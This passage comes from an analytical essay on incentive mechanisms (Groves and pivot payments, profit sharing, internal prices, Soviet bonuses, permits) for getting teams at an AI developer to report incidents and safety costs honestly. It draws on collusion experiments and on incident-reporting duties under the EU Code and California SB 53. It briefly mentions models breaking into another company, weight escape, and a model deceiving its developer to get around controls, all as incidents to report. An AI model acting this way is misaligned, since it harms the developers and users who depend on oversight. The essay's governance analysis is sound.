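Payments make more sense for near misses, where the main burden of reporting is the time it takes to write the report. But they attract trivial reports. If a report takes $500 of staff time to write and earns $1,000, a team gains $500 from each one, however unimportant. A thousand such reports would cost the developer $1 million, plus the time needed to read them, and an important warning could go unnoticed among them. If the payment were large enough, a team might even gain by letting near misses happen.

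The risk owner could pay only for reports that lead to a fix. This would discourage trivial reports, but also early warnings from engineers who aren't yet sure anything is wrong. One manufacturer in GAO's survey gave a monthly reward for the best safety suggestion, which limits the cost however many people take part. The same company gave workers a free lunch if nobody lost work time to an injury, so it rewarded people both for speaking up and for having nothing to report. GAO estimated that 14% of manufacturers rewarded behaviour such as pointing out hazards or suggesting improvements.

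### Finding incidents without the team's help

All these schemes work better if the developer can find incidents itself. When the chance of discovery rises from 20% to 50%, the fine needed for an incident with a harm of 60 falls from 240 to 60. System logs help if another unit keeps them and A can't edit them or switch them off. Users help too, because they see outputs that no internal monitor flagged. An incident that affects another company, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, is especially hard to hide because the other company may notice it first.

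How much a developer saves when teams report their own incidents depends on how it would otherwise find them. Kaplow and Shavell compare investigation, which starts after the authorities know something has happened, with monitoring, in which officers at fixed posts watch for violations. A confession ends an investigation but doesn't reduce the number of officers needed to monitor a road. Similarly, if the developer knows that customer data has leaked but not how, a prompt report from A could save weeks of work. But a program that scans all of a model's outputs costs about the same whether or not A is honest.

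The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tells developers that sign it to look beyond their own staff for incidents. They have to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also have to tell users and companies that build on their models how to report an incident directly, if such a channel exists. When a developer learns that its model led to a serious incident, or has good reason to suspect it, it has to send the authorities a first report within a set time:

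| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned) | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

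The developer has to send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after resolving it. It also has to keep its records for at least five years. The Code explains that developers need to start keeping records before an incident happens, because evidence about the events leading up to it is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone looks for it.

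The duty covers a model's whole life, including its development, so it appears to apply to a serious breach during internal testing. Near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no deadline of their own. A developer reports them as part of a serious incident report if it has found a related pattern. It may also have to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its models are too risky. For most near misses, the risk owner therefore still depends on the teams to report them.

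US state laws add further duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most categories of incident require actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. An Illinois law requires independent audits of large developers, which could uncover unreported incidents.

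These duties can make incidents harder to hide and more costly to report. If outside reports raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, the fine needed falls from 240 to 90. But if A also expects the regulator's questions to cause a delay that costs it 20 whenever an incident comes to light, the fine has to be 120. To limit this worry, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

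Deadlines may also affect the risk owner's behaviour. Under the Code, the deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's role, so an executive who is about to launch a product may prefer not to hear about an incident until afterwards. Teams will notice if their reports are unwelcome. The developer can reduce this problem by sending incident reports both to the executive in charge of the teams and to the separate officer who monitors risk, who has no product to launch.

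## When teams coordinate their reports

When every team pays for each recorded incident, the teams gain by keeping quiet together. They can gain by agreeing on their cost reports too. Honesty is each team's best choice whatever the others report, but nothing in the proof prevents all three from lying at once. Suppose each team reports 10 less than the monitor really costs it:

| Team | Private cost | Transfer if all are honest | Agreed report | Transfer under the agreement | Payoff under the agreement |
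|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The monitor still goes ahead, as it should, but the bill rises from 120 to 180 and each team gains 30 instead of 10.

Teams that coordinate do so by understating their costs, although a risk owner would normally look out for exaggeration. Each team's subsidy grows as the other teams' reported costs fall, so the developer may buy measures that cost more than the harm they prevent. If A's cost were 50, the true total would be 110 and the developer would be better off without the monitor. But if each team understated its cost by 10, the reported total would be 80 and the developer would buy the monitor. Each team would gain 10, and the developer would pay 140 to prevent harm worth 100.

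If *n* teams each understate by *d* and the decision stays the same, the bill rises by *n*(*n* − 1)*d*. With three teams and a *d* of 10, the increase is 60. Thirty teams could add 870 by each understating by 1. If our three teams all reported zero, the bill would be 300. The bill has no upper limit if the risk owner accepts negative reports from teams that want a measure.

### Why the agreement can hold

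A gains nothing from its own lie, because when B reports 30 and C reports 10, A receives 60 whether it reports 20 or its true cost of 30. B and C each gain 10 from A's lie, and A gains only from theirs. So A could report its true cost and still gain from the other two teams' lies.

But A rarely has much reason to break the agreement. A loses by lying only if the monitor goes ahead when A would rather have stopped it. If A's cost is 65, for example, it receives 60 under the agreement and loses 5, while an honest report would have stopped the monitor. The most A can lose this way is 10, because it understated its cost by only 10. The other teams' lies add 20 to A's transfer whenever the monitor goes ahead. If A expects the agreement to end once somebody breaks it, A will usually do better by keeping it. A can also watch for cheating, because it can work out the sum of the other teams' reports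 from its own transfer.

Loeb and Magat examined this problem in firms in *Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management* (1978). In Arnold and colleagues' summary, division managers can gain by jointly overstating their profits, but an agreement to do so isn't an equilibrium, because honesty remains each manager's best reply. Kunz and Pfeiffer showed in 1999 that cooperation can still be rational over several rounds if some managers may be the kind who return favours and punish betrayal. Cooperation should then fade as the last round approaches.

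Teams that can enforce their agreements are harder to stop from coordinating their reports. According to Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber's *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (2011), Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no Groves mechanism is safe from coalitions, even if the only possible coalition has just two members.

Under the payment formula, A's transfer must be larger with the monitor than without it by H minus the other teams' reports, whatever *k* is. If B changes its report by 10, that gap changes by 10, so A's transfer must change in at least one of the two cases. B can therefore raise A's transfer at no cost to itself as long as the decision stays the same, and A can do the same for B.

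Under pivot payments, a team helps the others by overstating its costs, because each team's charge for stopping the monitor shrinks as the other reports rise. If all three teams report 50, the developer doesn't adopt the monitor, and nobody pays because any two reports add up to the 100 the monitor is worth. The teams save 90, and the developer loses protection worth 100. Two teams can also do this without the third, since A and B can block the monitor and pay nothing by each reporting 100. Collusion therefore leads to too many safety measures under the subsidies and too few under pivot payments.

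In 1977 Tideman and Tullock defended the payments by pointing out that coalitions can manipulate any group process, including markets and majority votes. A risk owner would still want to know how readily people form such coalitions, and the only direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

### Two managers and a chat window

Arnold and colleagues ran the laboratory test closest to the risk owner's problem. They recruited 198 students and employees of Clausthal University of Technology to play division managers. Each manager shared 120 units of a resource with one other manager, and a computer played headquarters. A round had four steps:

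1. Each manager privately learned how productive their division was that round, on a scale of eight values from 1.4 to 2.1.
2. Each reported a productivity to headquarters.
3. The computer split the units equally if the reports matched. Otherwise the manager with the higher report got 80 units, or 100 if the reports differed by more than 0.3.
4. The managers earned points and saw each other's reports.

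After 12 practice rounds against a computer, each manager played 10 paid rounds with the same anonymous partner. Under Groves payments, a manager earned 10% of the sum of their own division's actual profit and the other division's reported profit. Under profit sharing, both managers earned 10% of the firm's actual profit. In some treatments, partners could chat anonymously before reporting, but they couldn't make binding agreements or pay each other.

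Overstating productivity in this game is like understating a cost in the monitor example, because it raises the partner's pay but not the manager's own. Suppose both managers have a productivity of 1.8. Each earns 8.4 points if both report honestly and 10.2 if both claim 2.1. A manager who agrees to claim 2.1 but then reports honestly earns 10.8. Seven points were worth one euro, so breaking the agreement would have earned the manager only about 9 cents more than keeping it.

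| Treatment | Truthful reports | Overstated | Understated | Headquarters' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, no chat | 44.47% | 36.58% | 18.95% | 3.03 |
| Groves, chat | 21.50% | 72.75% | 5.75% | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64.25% | 30.50% | 5.25% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing, no chat | 48.75% | 32.00% | 19.25% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73.25% | 18.75% | 8.00% | 0.63 |

The last column gives the loss per pair and round, compared with what headquarters would have earned from honest reports after paying the managers.

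With Groves payments, chat halved the share of truthful reports. Partners told each other their true productivity in 259 of 271 messages, then agreed on what to tell headquarters. When they agreed to misreport, they followed the agreement in 236 of 247 reports. They still did so in 23 of 24 such reports in the last round, when Kunz and Pfeiffer's model would predict that the agreements collapse.

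The figures come from a January 2006 draft. The version that the *European Accounting Review* published in 2008 reaches the same conclusions about the two payment schemes and the effect of chat, but covers only the four treatments without audits.

### What the audits changed

In the audit treatment, the computer checked 2 of a session's 20 participants each round. Anyone it caught misreporting lost that round's points, while their partner lost nothing. The share of truthful reports rose from 21.5% to 64.25%, and the average overstatement fell from 0.21 to 0.09.

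But participants kept their agreements to lie almost as reliably as before, in 119 of 126 reports. Only three of the 20 pairs agreed to tell the truth in nearly every round, and the rest switched between honest and false reports.

The penalty was too small to make collusion unprofitable. Two managers who always claimed 2.1 could expect 9.06 points a round with the audits, more than the 8.45 they could expect from honesty. Without audits, they could expect 9.9 from the same lie. An audit chance of about 17%, instead of 10%, would have removed the gain.

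A risk owner who audits cost reports has a similar problem. In the monitor example, the agreement brings A 20 from the other teams' lies. If audits catch one false report in ten, the fine for understating a cost has to exceed 200, or $20 million, before A expects to lose money by keeping the agreement. Any fine would give A a reason to break it if A looked only at its own transfer. The audits in the experiment also revealed true productivity with certainty, and an audit of a team's costs could rarely do the same.

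### Why headquarters earned more from profit sharing

Under profit sharing, lying together doesn't raise the managers' pay. If both managers overstate their productivity by 0.1, the computer still splits the units the same way, and actual profit doesn't change. Under Groves payments, the same lie raises both managers' pay at headquarters' expense.

But managers under profit sharing have to guess how much their partner will exaggerate. Without chat, they often guessed wrong, and only 30% of pairs' reports formed an equilibrium, compared with 75% with chat. Talking helped headquarters here because managers used it to get the resource to the right place.

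Profit sharing with chat cost headquarters significantly less than any of the Groves treatments. Without chat, headquarters' average loss under profit sharing was less than half that under Groves payments, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

The result also depends on the version of the payments. Arnold and colleagues set *k* to zero, as in the original monitor example, and note that under other versions managers may gain by jointly understating their profits. The managers in the experiment also had no effort to hide and knew exactly how productive they were, so it doesn't test the other problems of profit sharing.

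### Confusion without collusion

Most participants misreported at least some of the time even when they couldn't talk. In the Groves treatment without chat, more than half the reports were false, but both managers in a pair overstated at the same time in only 33 of 190 cases, and only one pair clearly colluded.

Many of the others seem to have misunderstood the rule. After the experiment, Arnold and colleagues asked the participants what would be best for them if they played only once and already knew their partner's report. Without chat, 63% correctly answered that they should be honest. With chat, only 50% did. The answers help separate confusion from collusion:

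| What the participant thought was best | Average overstatement without chat | Average overstatement with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Telling the truth | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Understating | −0.03 | 0.17 |

When people couldn't chat, they largely did what they thought was best for themselves. When they could, those who knew that honesty was best for them individually still overstated almost as much as those who didn't. The ones who knew chose to help their partner, who helped them in return.

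According to Arnold and colleagues, earlier experiments on company budgets also found many false reports but little collusion. In Waller and Bishop's *An Experimental Study of Incentive Pay Schemes, Communication, and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (1990), 48% of reports under the Groves scheme were truthful, 33% overstatements and 19% understatements. Waller and Bishop attributed the misreporting partly to the scheme's difficulty. The scheme still led to more honest reporting than paying managers on their own division's profit.

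Chow, Hirst and Shields (1994) likewise found more truthful reports under the Groves scheme than under division profit or under Weitzman's scheme, which rewards managers for setting ambitious targets and meeting them. Chow, Hwang and Liao (2000) found fewer and smaller lies under the Groves scheme than under another scheme designed to reveal managers' information, but more and larger lies than under division profit combined with audits.

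These comparisons make the Groves scheme look somewhat better than it is. Arnold and colleagues point out that none of the rival schemes suited a firm whose divisions compete for the same resource, so theory already predicted that managers would misreport under them.

### What a clearer explanation achieves

Participants have done even worse with pivot payments. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) had groups of five and ten people decide on a public project. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) report in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* that fewer than 10% of the bids in that experiment were truthful. Attiyeh and colleagues left the reason open.

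Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that experience teaches little about the advantage of honesty because, in any particular round, some false reports do just as well. A team whose cost is 30 might report 35 for years without seeing any disadvantage.

Mori and Kawagoe therefore tried different ways of informing people. Participants who played with many different values for the project made smaller errors. Giving people detailed tables of what each combination of reports would earn them helped more, raising truthful bids from 16% to 47%, according to Homma and colleagues. A risk owner could easily give each team such a table, but more than half the bids were still false when participants had one.

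The design of the decision may matter as much as the explanation. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy also have other Nash equilibria, some of which lead to the wrong decision. The three reports of 50 that block the monitor under pivot payments are an example, since no team can do better by changing its own report and the developer loses a worthwhile measure.

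Cason and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared pivot payments with a Groves scheme that has no such bad equilibria. The Groves scheme requires that the decision be about an amount, and that each participant have an ideal amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. According to Gantner and colleagues, people played dominant strategies in 50% of outcomes with pivot payments and 81% with the Groves scheme.

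This suggests that a risk owner should, where possible, ask how much of the model's traffic a monitor should cover instead of whether to have one. Any false report then changes the coverage and leaves the team worse off, so the team can learn from its mistakes. But this doesn't prevent collusion, because a small lie moves the coverage only slightly from what the team wants. The team loses very little, and the lie can still raise the other teams' transfers noticeably.

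False reports don't always lead to bad decisions, because the errors can cancel out or be too small to change the decision. In an experiment, Homma and colleagues found that pivot payments led to the right decision more often than voluntary contributions did. They also cite a 2006 experiment by Healy in which Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments were the most efficient of five ways to provide a public good.

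### A majority that can talk

Better explanations could even make collusion easier. Gantner and colleagues gave their 80 participants payoff tables and told them exactly what every option was worth to everyone. Each group of five had a majority of three people with identical interests and a minority of two. They used pivot payments to decide on four projects, two of which divided them:

| Project | Worth to each of the three | Worth to each of the two | Total | Should the group choose it? |
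|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | −20 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Delta | 10 | −40 | −50 | No |

The majority could get its way on both by reporting the most extreme values allowed, −60 for Beta and 60 for Delta. If all three did so, none of them would pay a charge, whatever the minority reported.

Without chat, few groups managed to coordinate their reports, even after several rounds. In the last three of the ten rounds, these groups chose the best combination of projects 54% of the time. When people could chat anonymously with others on their own side, the majority got exactly the projects it wanted in 63% of the first three rounds and 92% of the last three. Gantner and colleagues concluded that the mechanism "breaks down completely". In the published version, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2013) likewise found little collusion without communication.

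The majority's advantage would worry a risk owner who uses pivot payments. If the pre-training and post-training teams both dislike a monitor that the product team badly needs, they can block it without paying anything, as A and B did by reporting 100 each. Reports that large would look suspicious, but smaller exaggerations may also be enough.

### From students to teams at a developer

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Those in the Clausthal experiment earned an average of €12.30 plus a €10 show-up fee. In the monitor example, each team gains an extra $2 million from the agreement to understate costs. A sum that large gives teams more reason both to study the rule, which should reduce confusion, and to collude.

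Teams at a developer could collude more easily than the participants in the experiment. They know each other, talk every day and expect to keep working together, while the participants had only a short anonymous chat and ten rounds. Arnold and colleagues note that people generally cooperate more when they have more direct contact. Teams can also return favours with chips or engineers' time, which the experiment didn't allow. Such exchanges can arise naturally, as they did when the researchers at Google Brain pooled their computing credits, though those researchers weren't cheating anyone.

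On the other hand, the participants were cheating a computer that played headquarters, which causes less guilt than cheating an employer. They also had no job to lose, and their lies would hurt nobody outside the experiment. A team lead who proposes a false report in writing risks dismissal, and one colleague who objects can expose the agreement.

The number of teams also matters. The Clausthal managers had to trust only one partner. A survey that Gantner and colleagues cite found that experiments without communication produced some collusion between two firms but little among three or more, while collusion was common when firms could communicate. Three teams that talk daily may easily reach an agreement, but thirty would struggle to keep one secret.

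So the percentages don't apply to an AI developer. The comparison between treatments is more informative, because the pay rule was the same with and without chat, and a few minutes of typed chat changed what people reported. A risk owner can't prevent this by stopping teams from talking, since they need to talk to build the monitor.

The risk owner can limit the damage by refusing reports that are clearly too low. If the risk owner can prove from logs and staffing records that the monitor costs the teams at least 25, 35 and 15, each team can understate its true cost by at most 5, and the bill can't exceed 150. Teams would also be warier of understating if low reports could lead to smaller budgets, although that threat otherwise encourages exaggeration. But records contain little evidence about the cost of delay, so the lowest figure the risk owner can prove may be far below the true one.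 If the risk owner guesses and sets the limit too high, a team with a low cost will have to overstate it, and the developer may miss a monitor worth having.

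## Other ways to get safety work done, compared

A risk owner doesn't have to pay teams for honest reports. It can order the work, set resources aside for it, or borrow one of several schemes that economists have studied for similar problems. Here is how they compare for the monitor, which prevents harm worth 100 and costs the teams 30, 40 and 20:

| Method | What the risk owner must know | What a team can gain by lying | Who pays |
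|---|---|---|---|
| Groves subsidies | H, and whether the teams did the work | Nothing, unless teams lie together | The developer pays 120 |
| Direct order | Whether the monitor is necessary, and whether it runs | An exemption, if the risk owner grants any | The teams bear 90 |
| Fixed share of chips or staff for safety | The total, and which work counts as safety | Chips for relabelled work | Whoever would have used the chips, while teams still bear any delay |
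| Profit sharing | Every team's actual costs and results | Nothing, if the others are honest | The developer and the teams, in proportion to their shares |
| Menu of internal prices | Roughly what chips are worth to different teams | Nothing, with a good menu | The team, at the price it picks |
| Bonus for meeting a self-chosen target | Each team's actual cost afterwards | A looser starting target | The developer pays the bonus |
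| Permits or auctions | The harm from each extra unit of risky activity, and how much each team does | Depends on how teams get the permits | The teams, unless permits are free |

### Orders and risk limits

With a direct order, the risk owner tells the teams to install the monitor and nobody reports a cost. This is quick, needs no budget and doesn't turn a duty into a service for sale. The risk owner still has to check that the monitor runs, as with every other method.

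Orders make most sense when the developer has already fixed how much risk it will accept, as signatories of the EU Code must. If the model is over that limit and only the monitor will bring it under, the developer needs the monitor even if it costs 200, so the risk owner doesn't have to compare the monitor's benefit of 100 with its cost of 90. A payment rule wouldn't help, because no report could change the decision.

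Costs do matter if either the monitor or the stricter filter would meet the limit. The filter costs 80 in total, so a risk owner who orders the monitor wastes 10. Pivot payments would find the filter, and H drops out of the calculation because both measures meet the limit:

| Team | Cost of the monitor | Cost of the filter | What the other two teams would pay for each | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
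| A | 30 | 5 | Monitor 60, filter 75 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 60 | Monitor 50, filter 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 15 | Monitor 70, filter 65 | 0 |

A's report changes the decision to the filter, which costs the other two teams 15 more, so A pays 15. B would save 20 with the monitor, but if B exaggerated enough to get the monitor, it would owe 30. The payments save the developer $1 million in this example, which may not justify the trouble of running them if the risk owner can usually guess the cheapest measure.

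But even under orders, people still make claims about cost when they set the limit or ask for an exception. If the risk owner excuses any team that would lose more than 50, all three teams have a reason to claim they would lose 51. The limit itself can also depend on cost. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit a quarter of their computing power to safety before their models score 205 on a capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the quarter on what nuclear plants spend on safety, and prefers it to stricter proposals partly because companies might accept it.

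So a developer that relies on orders also needs honest cost figures, but less often. It could use pivot payments only for exceptions. Suppose A asks to be excused from work that costs it 30, and B could keep the model within the limit by doing extra work that costs B 25. If both report honestly, A gets its exemption and pays 25. If B exaggerates its cost to block the exemption, A does the work and the model still meets the limit, but B pays 30, which is more than the 25 it saves.

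### Release gates and safety sign-off

Most of the developers' practices described earlier, such as Anthropic's sign-off on deployment plans and OpenAI's required safeguards for dangerous capabilities, are orders. A pause is the bluntest order. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

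A gate also has to be enforced. According to a 2026 New Yorker article that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the requirement was "kind of completely ignored". A member of OpenAI's board heard about it from an employee, after Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Payments wouldn't have helped, because the failure was in checking whether people followed the rule.

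### Setting a share aside

If safety work gets a fixed share of chips or staff, the risk owner doesn't have to ask how much each measure burdens the teams. But the share covers only part of that burden. Suppose the monitor's burden of 90 is made up of 50 in chips and staff time and 40 in delay. A safety budget can supply the 50, but the teams still lose the 40 and so have a reason to resist. The share will also rarely match what worthwhile measures need. If they need 80 in chips this quarter and the budget is 50, the developer has to drop some of them. If they need only 20, the other 30 goes to the next safety project, however little it achieves.

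OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team is the best-known attempt, and it failed. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) found that the team got its chips from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it had 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed the better chips went to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

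To avoid this, a pledge would have to name the total, the period and the type of chip, and somebody outside the ordinary budget process would have to check it. Some developers now publish figures that would help. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That figure describes one week's use, not a reserved share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

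Setting aside a share of chips for safety also doesn't determine who gives them up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If safety takes chips from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes them from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to learn but makes customers wait for better models. The more customers would gain when the lab finishes its frontier work, the stronger the case for taking the chips from customers alone.

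In Gan's baseline, early safety work at customers' expense cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Another of Gan's results favours fixed shares. If a lab is choosing among the model's constant-share rules, it loses little by committing to one before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability.

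That exception may be common, and it gives teams a way to lie. If A can call 10 of its ordinary training "safety", it gets 10 in chips from the safety budget. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in limiting capability research across companies. They want a definition that still works when companies describe their work differently, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI development.

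Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload. They argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tries to cheat. That accuracy would easily distinguish their two example companies, which use 66% and 20% of their chips for capability research. But an error of six percentage points would be as large as the share that Anthropic reported for safety.

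### Sharing the profit

Under profit sharing, each team gets part of the developer's actual result, so a team that causes a bad decision shares the loss. In the laboratory, when managers could talk to each other, headquarters did better with profit sharing than with Groves payments. The main drawback is that teams have less reason to work hard. In the earlier example, A could spend 3 to cut the monitor's cost by 10, and would keep the whole 10 under a Groves subsidy. Suppose the 3 is effort that isn't recorded in any account. If three teams split the gain, A gets 3.3, which is barely worth the effort, and if four split it, A gets only 2.5 and won't make the effort.

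*Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (Friebel and Raith, 2006) models a firm in which two division managers work to create good projects, and a chief executive gives more resources to the division with the better project. Managers who are paid for their own division's results exaggerate how good their projects are. Pay that also depends on the other division's results makes them honest, but it gives each manager less reason to work hard, so the firm has to pay more to get the same effort.

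Friebel and Raith also consider a firm where one division manager, rather than a neutral chief executive, allocates resources. That manager sees the other manager's report before deciding, and so has a better chance to favour their own division. Preventing this always costs the firm more than getting managers to report honestly to a neutral chief executive. This is a reason not to make the head of product the risk owner, although the EU Code's description of risk ownership allows it.

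Rare disasters cause a further problem. If H reflects a 1% chance of losing 10,000, as before, the accounts will show only the monitor's cost of 90 in almost every year. If the three teams share the result equally, each would owe 3,333 after a disaster, which no team could pay. If A can lose at most 100, the monitor saves it an average of 1 and costs it 30, its third of the 90. The developer could instead credit the monitor with its estimated benefit of 100, but then the payments would again depend on somebody's estimate of H.

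### A menu of internal prices

*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Harris, Kriebel and Raviv) models effort more directly. Headquarters publishes a schedule of prices for a resource such as chips. Each manager picks a price, which determines how much of the resource the division gets. The manager receives fixed pay minus the charge for the resource at that price.

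To see how a choice can reveal private information, suppose A has to run the monitor and wants extra chips to make up for what it uses. The risk owner offers 10 units at a price of 1 each, or 30 units at 0.8 each:

| A's situation | Value of 10 units | Gain after paying 10 | Value of 30 units | Gain after paying 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to launch | 18 | 8 | 48 | 24 |
| Between launches | 12 | 2 | 20 | −4 |

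A picks the large package before a launch and the small one otherwise, so the risk owner learns which situation A is in without asking. If A pretended to be in the other situation, it would lose 16 or 6, depending on its actual situation.

The result depends on supply as well as on the hidden effort described earlier. The simple menu is best only if headquarters can obtain as much of the resource as the managers choose. If the resource might run short, as it often does at AI developers, the best scheme is similar but somewhat more complicated. The risk owner also has to know enough about the teams to set good prices. If the price of 30 units were 18 instead of 24, A would gain 2 from either the large or the small package between launches, and the risk owner could no longer learn anything from its choice.

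A menu works well for dividing up chips, but not for deciding on a shared measure. The monitor is worth having only if the three teams' costs total less than 100, and A's choice from a menu can't determine whether they do.

### The Soviet bonus

In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus that encouraged factories to announce realistic targets. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), analysed it and suggested that large companies might use something similar. Under the older system, managers understated what they could produce in order to get an easy target. The new system had three stages:

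1. Planners set a tentative target and a tentative bonus.
2. The enterprise chose its own target. For each unit it added to the tentative target, its planned bonus rose by *β*.
3. After production, the enterprise got an extra *α* for each unit above its own target and lost *γ* for each unit below it.

The scheme works if *α* < *β* < *γ*. Soviet rules required *α* to be at least 30% below *β*, and *γ* at least 30% above it. An enterprise that could produce more than its target would have earned more by promising the extra units, and one that fell short would have earned more by promising only what it could produce.

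Weitzman notes that the same formula works for cost estimates, where a lower figure is better. Suppose the risk owner gives team A a tentative cost target of 40 for the monitor and a tentative bonus of 10, with *α* = 0.7, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 1.3. A knows that the monitor will cost 30:

| A's chosen target | Planned bonus | Adjustment when the cost is 30 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | +7 | 17 |
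| 35 | 15 | +3.5 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | −6.5 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 30 | −13 | 17 |

If A isn't sure of its cost and doesn't mind risk, it picks a target that it has a (*γ* − *β*)/(*γ* − *α*) chance of meeting, which is 50% with these numbers. If the risk owner raises *γ* to 2.2, A picks a target it has an 80% chance of meeting. A team that dislikes risk will choose a more cautious target. Weitzman recommends basing *β* on the value of a promised unit, *α* on the value of an unexpected one, and *γ* on the damage from an unexpected shortfall.

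Unlike a Groves subsidy, the bonus requires the risk owner to measure A's actual cost, which is hard when much of the cost is delay. The bonus may work better for completion dates, since anyone can see when an evaluation is finished. A team could choose its own deadline and earn its bonus by meeting it, as long as somebody checks the evaluation's quality.

A also has a reason to lie before the scheme starts, because its bonus rises by 10 if it persuades the risk owner to raise the tentative target from 40 to 50. The ratchet effect also returns if the risk owner bases that target on past costs. Weitzman leaves this problem out of the formal model, but argues that the Soviet system reduced it by fixing the numbers for five years. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse how enterprises would behave if planners adjusted later targets. Weitzman called the scheme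 "a clever innovation" but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding it, and planners weren't always sure how strictly to apply it.

The bonus scheme also doesn't include a way to decide whether the monitor should go ahead. If the risk owner based that decision on the teams' targets, a team that disliked the monitor could stop it by naming a high enough target and giving up its bonus.

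### Permits for risky activity

A risk owner can also limit a risky activity and let teams trade the right to do it. Suppose teams want to run some of their model use without the monitor. The first unit of unmonitored use does harm of about 1, the second about 2, and so on. The first unit is worth about 12 to the teams, and each further unit is worth 1 less. If harm and value both change smoothly, the best amount is 6 units, where one more unit is worth 6 and does harm of 6.

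The risk owner doesn't know what unmonitored use is worth to the teams. Evan Kwerel proposed a solution for pollution in 1977. Firms report how much they would pay for each amount of pollution. The regulator issues permits up to the point where the reported value of one more equals its harm, and promises to buy back unused permits at that price. Firms then trade permits among themselves. Here is what happens if the teams' joint reports are honest, 4 too high or 4 too low:

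| Reported value of the first unit | Permits | Buy-back price | Market price | Unmonitored use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (honest) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If the teams exaggerate the value of permits, the risk owner issues too many, but the high buy-back price becomes the market price. If they understate it, permits are scarce, which also raises the price. Honest reports give the lowest price, which is what a team wants if it has to buy its permits.

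Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the scheme needs enough firms for a competitive market and requires each firm's pollution to do the same harm. Even then, honesty is a firm's best choice only if the others are honest. Three teams are too few for a competitive market, and an hour of unmonitored use may be far more dangerous in one team than in another.

Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, adds that firms' incentive to exaggerate depends on how they get their permits. If the permits are free, the teams in the example gain 18 by exaggerating. With honest reports, they get 6 permits and use them all, for a value of 54. If they exaggerate by 4, they get 8 permits, use 4 that are worth 40 in all, and sell the other 4 back for 32. Montero proves that firms with free permits will exaggerate as much as they can. An ordinary auction may not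 help, because bidders often understate their demand to keep the price low.

Montero's solution is an auction with partial refunds:

1. Each team bids by stating how many permits it would buy at each price.
2. The risk owner works out what each extra permit for that team would cost everyone else, counting both the harm and the other teams' bids.
3. The team gets permits up to the point where its bid equals that cost, and pays the resulting price for each.
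4. It then gets a refund, so that its total payment equals what its permits cost everyone else.

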